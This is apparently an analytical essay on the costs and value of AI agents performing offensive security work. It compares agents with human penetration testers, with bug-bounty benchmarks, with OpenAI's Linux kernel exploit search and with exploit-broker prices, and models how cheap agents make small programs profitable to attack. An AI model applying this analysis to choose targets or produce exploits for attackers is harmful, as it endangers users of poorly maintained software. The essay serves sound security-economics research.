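For longer attacks, even one organisation can give two different estimates of how long a human would take. *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* describes a 32-step test attack across four networks, designed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute puts the time for a human expert at 14 hours in its paper and 20 hours in its blog post. A full attempt by an agent costs about £65.

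If an expert costs £50 an hour, needs 14 to 20 hours and always succeeds, the attack costs £700 to £1,000 by hand. The agent would be cheaper per completed attack if it finished more than about 9% of its attempts, or 6.5% if the human needs the full 20 hours.

### Ten professionals and an agent on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measured comparison. Ten security professionals and several agents attacked the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work.

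The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model gives tasks to other models, and a triage step tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the tasks. Both ran for 16 hours, but only findings from the first ten hours counted.

The version with several models submitted 11 findings, of which nine (82%) were valid. It came second overall, behind one of the professionals, on a score that rewarded serious flaws and technically difficult attacks.

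The paper's abstract reports this result together with a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants", compared with $60 for a professional. But the $18 variant was the one that used GPT-5, and only six of its 11 submissions were valid. The variant with nine valid findings cost $59 an hour, about the same as the professional. The $60 rate is based on an average salary of about $125,000 a year, not on what the participants were paid.

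Cost per hour is a poor measure of an agent's value because it depends on how fast the agent works. ARTEMIS had up to eight models working at once. If they had run one after another, it would have cost less per hour but taken longer to find the same flaws. Codex, which also took part, stopped after less than 20 minutes with four valid findings. Two other agents refused the task and a third got stuck at the start, so their cost per finding would be undefined however little they cost per hour.

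We can calculate a rough cost per valid finding from the published results. In the table, we assume ARTEMIS cost the same amount each hour, so ten hours cost ten sixteenths of the full bill.

| Attacker | Valid findings | Cost of ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | $182 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | $590 | $66 |
| Average professional at $60 an hour | 6.9 | $600 | $87 |
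| Average professional at the $2,000 fee | 6.9 | $2,000 | $290 |

Both versions of ARTEMIS were cheaper per finding than the average professional. But individual professionals made anywhere from three to 13 valid findings. At $60 an hour, the two best cost $46 per finding, less than the better version of ARTEMIS, while the two least productive cost $200. A company that hires one tester may not know in advance how productive that tester will be.

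The cost difference almost disappears if someone has to check the submissions. The professionals submitted 71 findings, of which 69 were valid. If each check takes half an hour and costs $50, the cost per valid finding rises to $122 for ARTEMIS with GPT-5, $127 for ARTEMIS with several models, and $138 for the average professional paid $60 an hour.

A member of the research team also watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them if they did anything dangerous. At $60 an hour, ten hours of watching would cost $600, more than either version of ARTEMIS spent on its models in that time. An attacker wouldn't pay for this, but a company might want it when testing systems its customers are using.

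The agent and the professionals also found different things. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS had trouble using the page and reported only minor configuration mistakes. But both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server that none of the professionals did. The professionals gave up on it because their browsers would not load its web page. An organisation that wants both kinds of finding may have to pay for the agent and the professionals.

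Lin and colleagues warn that their sample was too small for firm statistical conclusions. The test was also easier than a real attack in one respect, because the university's IT staff knew about it and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably find more, though not necessarily for less money.

### What companies pay for reported flaws

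Many software makers run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. These payments are another measure of what an agent's work is worth. *BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, is a benchmark of 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems. Each flaw had earned someone a bounty, ranging from $10 to $30,485.

The benchmark has three tasks. In Detect, the agent has to find a flaw and write an exploit for it. In Exploit, it receives the details of a particular flaw and has to exploit it. In Patch, it has to repair a particular flaw without breaking the rest of the program.

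OpenAI's Codex patched 36 of the 40 flaws but exploited only 13. Claude Code patched 35 and exploited 23. The three agents that Zhang and colleagues built were more balanced between patching and exploiting, with 18 to 24 patches and 16 to 27 exploits.

These counts don't show how much the work was worth, because the largest bounty was more than 3,000 times the smallest. Suppose an attempt costs $5 and one in four succeeds, so each success costs $20. The agent would lose money on a $10 bounty. It would break even on the $30,485 bounty if one in about 6,100 attempts succeeded.

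Only Detect resembles the work that companies pay bounty hunters to do. A company wouldn't pay someone to exploit a flaw after giving them its details. For Patch, the bounty is better understood as a rough measure of how much the flaw mattered to the company than as the price of a repair.

One of the flaws was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Any user could delete another user's project because the program didn't check whether they had permission. An agent fixed the flaw by adding one condition to a database query. The fix is easy once someone knows about the flaw, so the bounty mainly paid for finding it.

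OpenAI made a similar comparison for its October search of the Linux kernel. It estimated that the 948 flaws could have earned up to $66.3 million in rewards, an average of about $70,000 each. That is 55 times the API cost of $1,280 per flaw.

It would have been hard to collect that much. Reward programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, and other people had already found some of these. The programmes also specify which systems an exploit must defeat, and only 21 of OpenAI's root exploits worked on the hardened version of Linux used in Google's kernelCTF competition. At $70,000 each, they would earn about $1.5 million, only slightly more than the $1.2 million API cost of the whole search.

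The $66.3 million is a fair measure of what the flaws might have been worth one at a time, but not of what anyone would have paid for all of them. By early November, when OpenAI published its results, entrants in kernelCTF had demonstrated 26 root exploits in 2026. OpenAI's agents found 36 times as many flaws in one search. A programme that set its rewards for a few dozen exploits a year would probably lower them, or stop paying, if hundreds arrived at once.

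### Why a price can be far above the cost

Brokers, which buy exploits and resell them, often to governments, offer the highest prices. They have offered millions of dollars for a chain of exploits that takes over a phone, compared with $1,280 for a Linux flaw.

But these are very different products. A phone chain has to get past several protections in a row, and the most expensive kind works without the owner touching anything. OpenAI's exploits are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. A fair comparison would need the cost of having an agent build a complete phone chain.

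An exploit can sell for far more than it cost to make, even counting the seller's work on failed attempts. Its price depends on what the buyer can do with it and whether a cheaper one is available.

Buyers pay partly for exclusivity. Once the software's maker learns about a flaw and fixes it, the exploit stops working on every updated device. A buyer therefore wants to be sure the seller hasn't sold the same exploit to others, who might use it carelessly and reveal it. Suppose an exploit is worth $10,000 a day to its owner. It is worth $1 million if the flaw stays secret for 100 days, but only $100,000 if someone else's agent finds the flaw and the maker fixes it after ten days, although it cost the same to make.

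An exploit's price also depends on its reliability. In most benchmarks, an exploit counts if it works once on a test machine that the agent can restart any number of times. A spy agency may get only one try on a phone whose exact model and software version it doesn't know. Making an exploit work on many versions takes more testing, and published API costs generally leave that testing out.

An exploit that crashes the phone could warn the owner, and investigators might then find the flaw. A buyer will pay extra for an exploit that leaves few traces. The agents in these tests had no reason to hide, so we can't tell from their costs how much stealth would add to the cost of an exploit.

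An agent can discover techniques that are worth more than a single exploit. OpenAI examined a sample of 166 of its Linux exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new even to the outside experts it consulted, according to Radar Digital. An attacker could use a new technique with other flaws, so it might stay useful after developers repair the flaw it first exploited. OpenAI has kept the details secret. Dividing the bill by 948 flaws leaves out the value of these techniques.

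High prices also depend on scarcity. A seller can charge close to what a phone exploit chain is worth to the buyer when few people can build one. If agents let many people build equivalent chains, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of production. Multiplying the number of exploits an agent could write by today's broker price therefore overestimates their value.

Prices might not fall for every kind of exploit, however. If defenders use agents to remove the flaws that are easiest to find, the remaining ones will be harder to exploit, and a working exploit chain could become more expensive. The effect on the market depends on whether sellers find flaws faster than software makers repair them, which we can't determine from the cost per exploit.

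### Programs that were too small to attack

Attackers don't have to sell an exploit to make money from it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) give a simple model for an attacker who uses an exploit directly, in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*:

value of an exploit = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

When an exploit is expensive, an attack makes sense only if it brings in a lot of money from each victim or reaches many victims, so attackers have a reason to concentrate on popular software. A lower cost makes programs with fewer users worth attacking too.

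Suppose an attacker can make $4 from each victim. An expert would need 100 hours at $100 an hour, or $10,000, to find a flaw and write the exploit. An agent could do it for $600, including failed runs. The attacker is choosing between a program with 500 users and one with a million, and could reach every user of either.

| | 500 users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before the cost of the exploit | $2,000 | $4,000,000 |
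| Value with a $10,000 exploit | −$8,000 | $3,990,000 |
| Value with a $600 exploit | $1,400 | $3,999,400 |

The agent makes almost no difference to the attack on the popular program, which was already profitable. But it turns an $8,000 loss on the small program into a $1,400 profit. The number of victims needed to break even falls from 2,500 to 150.

The popular program would probably be harder to exploit in practice, because its makers can afford better security. That gives the attacker another reason to prefer small programs. Exploiting one small program doesn't earn much, but an agent can attack many of them.

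The profit on the small program is easy to wipe out, though. If a person has to spend 20 hours getting the agent out of dead ends, as Hacktron's researcher did, labour at $100 an hour adds $2,000 to the cost and the attack loses $600. If reaching each victim and collecting the money costs $3, the profit per victim falls to $1 and the attack loses $100. An attacker may also have to search several small programs before finding one with a usable flaw, and the original $600 cost has to include those searches.

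The costs that API figures leave out, such as labour, matter most for the small targets that cheap exploits are supposed to make worth attacking. Another $2,000 of labour would hardly matter for a program with a million users.

A model could also increase the profit per victim, for example by reading stolen files and picking out the ones whose owner would pay the most to keep them private. If that raised the profit per victim from $4 to $8, the attack on the small program would be worth $3,400 instead of $1,400. The cost per exploit would stay at $600, so someone who tracked only that figure would miss the change.

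In *Offense at Scale*, the security company Irregular expects attackers to try more often as the expected cost of a successful break-in falls. Defenders have to investigate alerts from failed attempts as well as successful ones. If an attacker's cost per attempt falls by 90% and the attacker makes ten times as many attempts, the attacker's spending stays the same, but a company that has a person check every alert has ten times as much checking to do.

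The small program in the example may also have only one volunteer to repair it. A repair that takes a day and costs $800 would be worth paying for, because it would prevent a $2,000 theft. But each user would lose only $4, so no single user has much reason to pay for the repair, and the volunteer would do the work unpaid.
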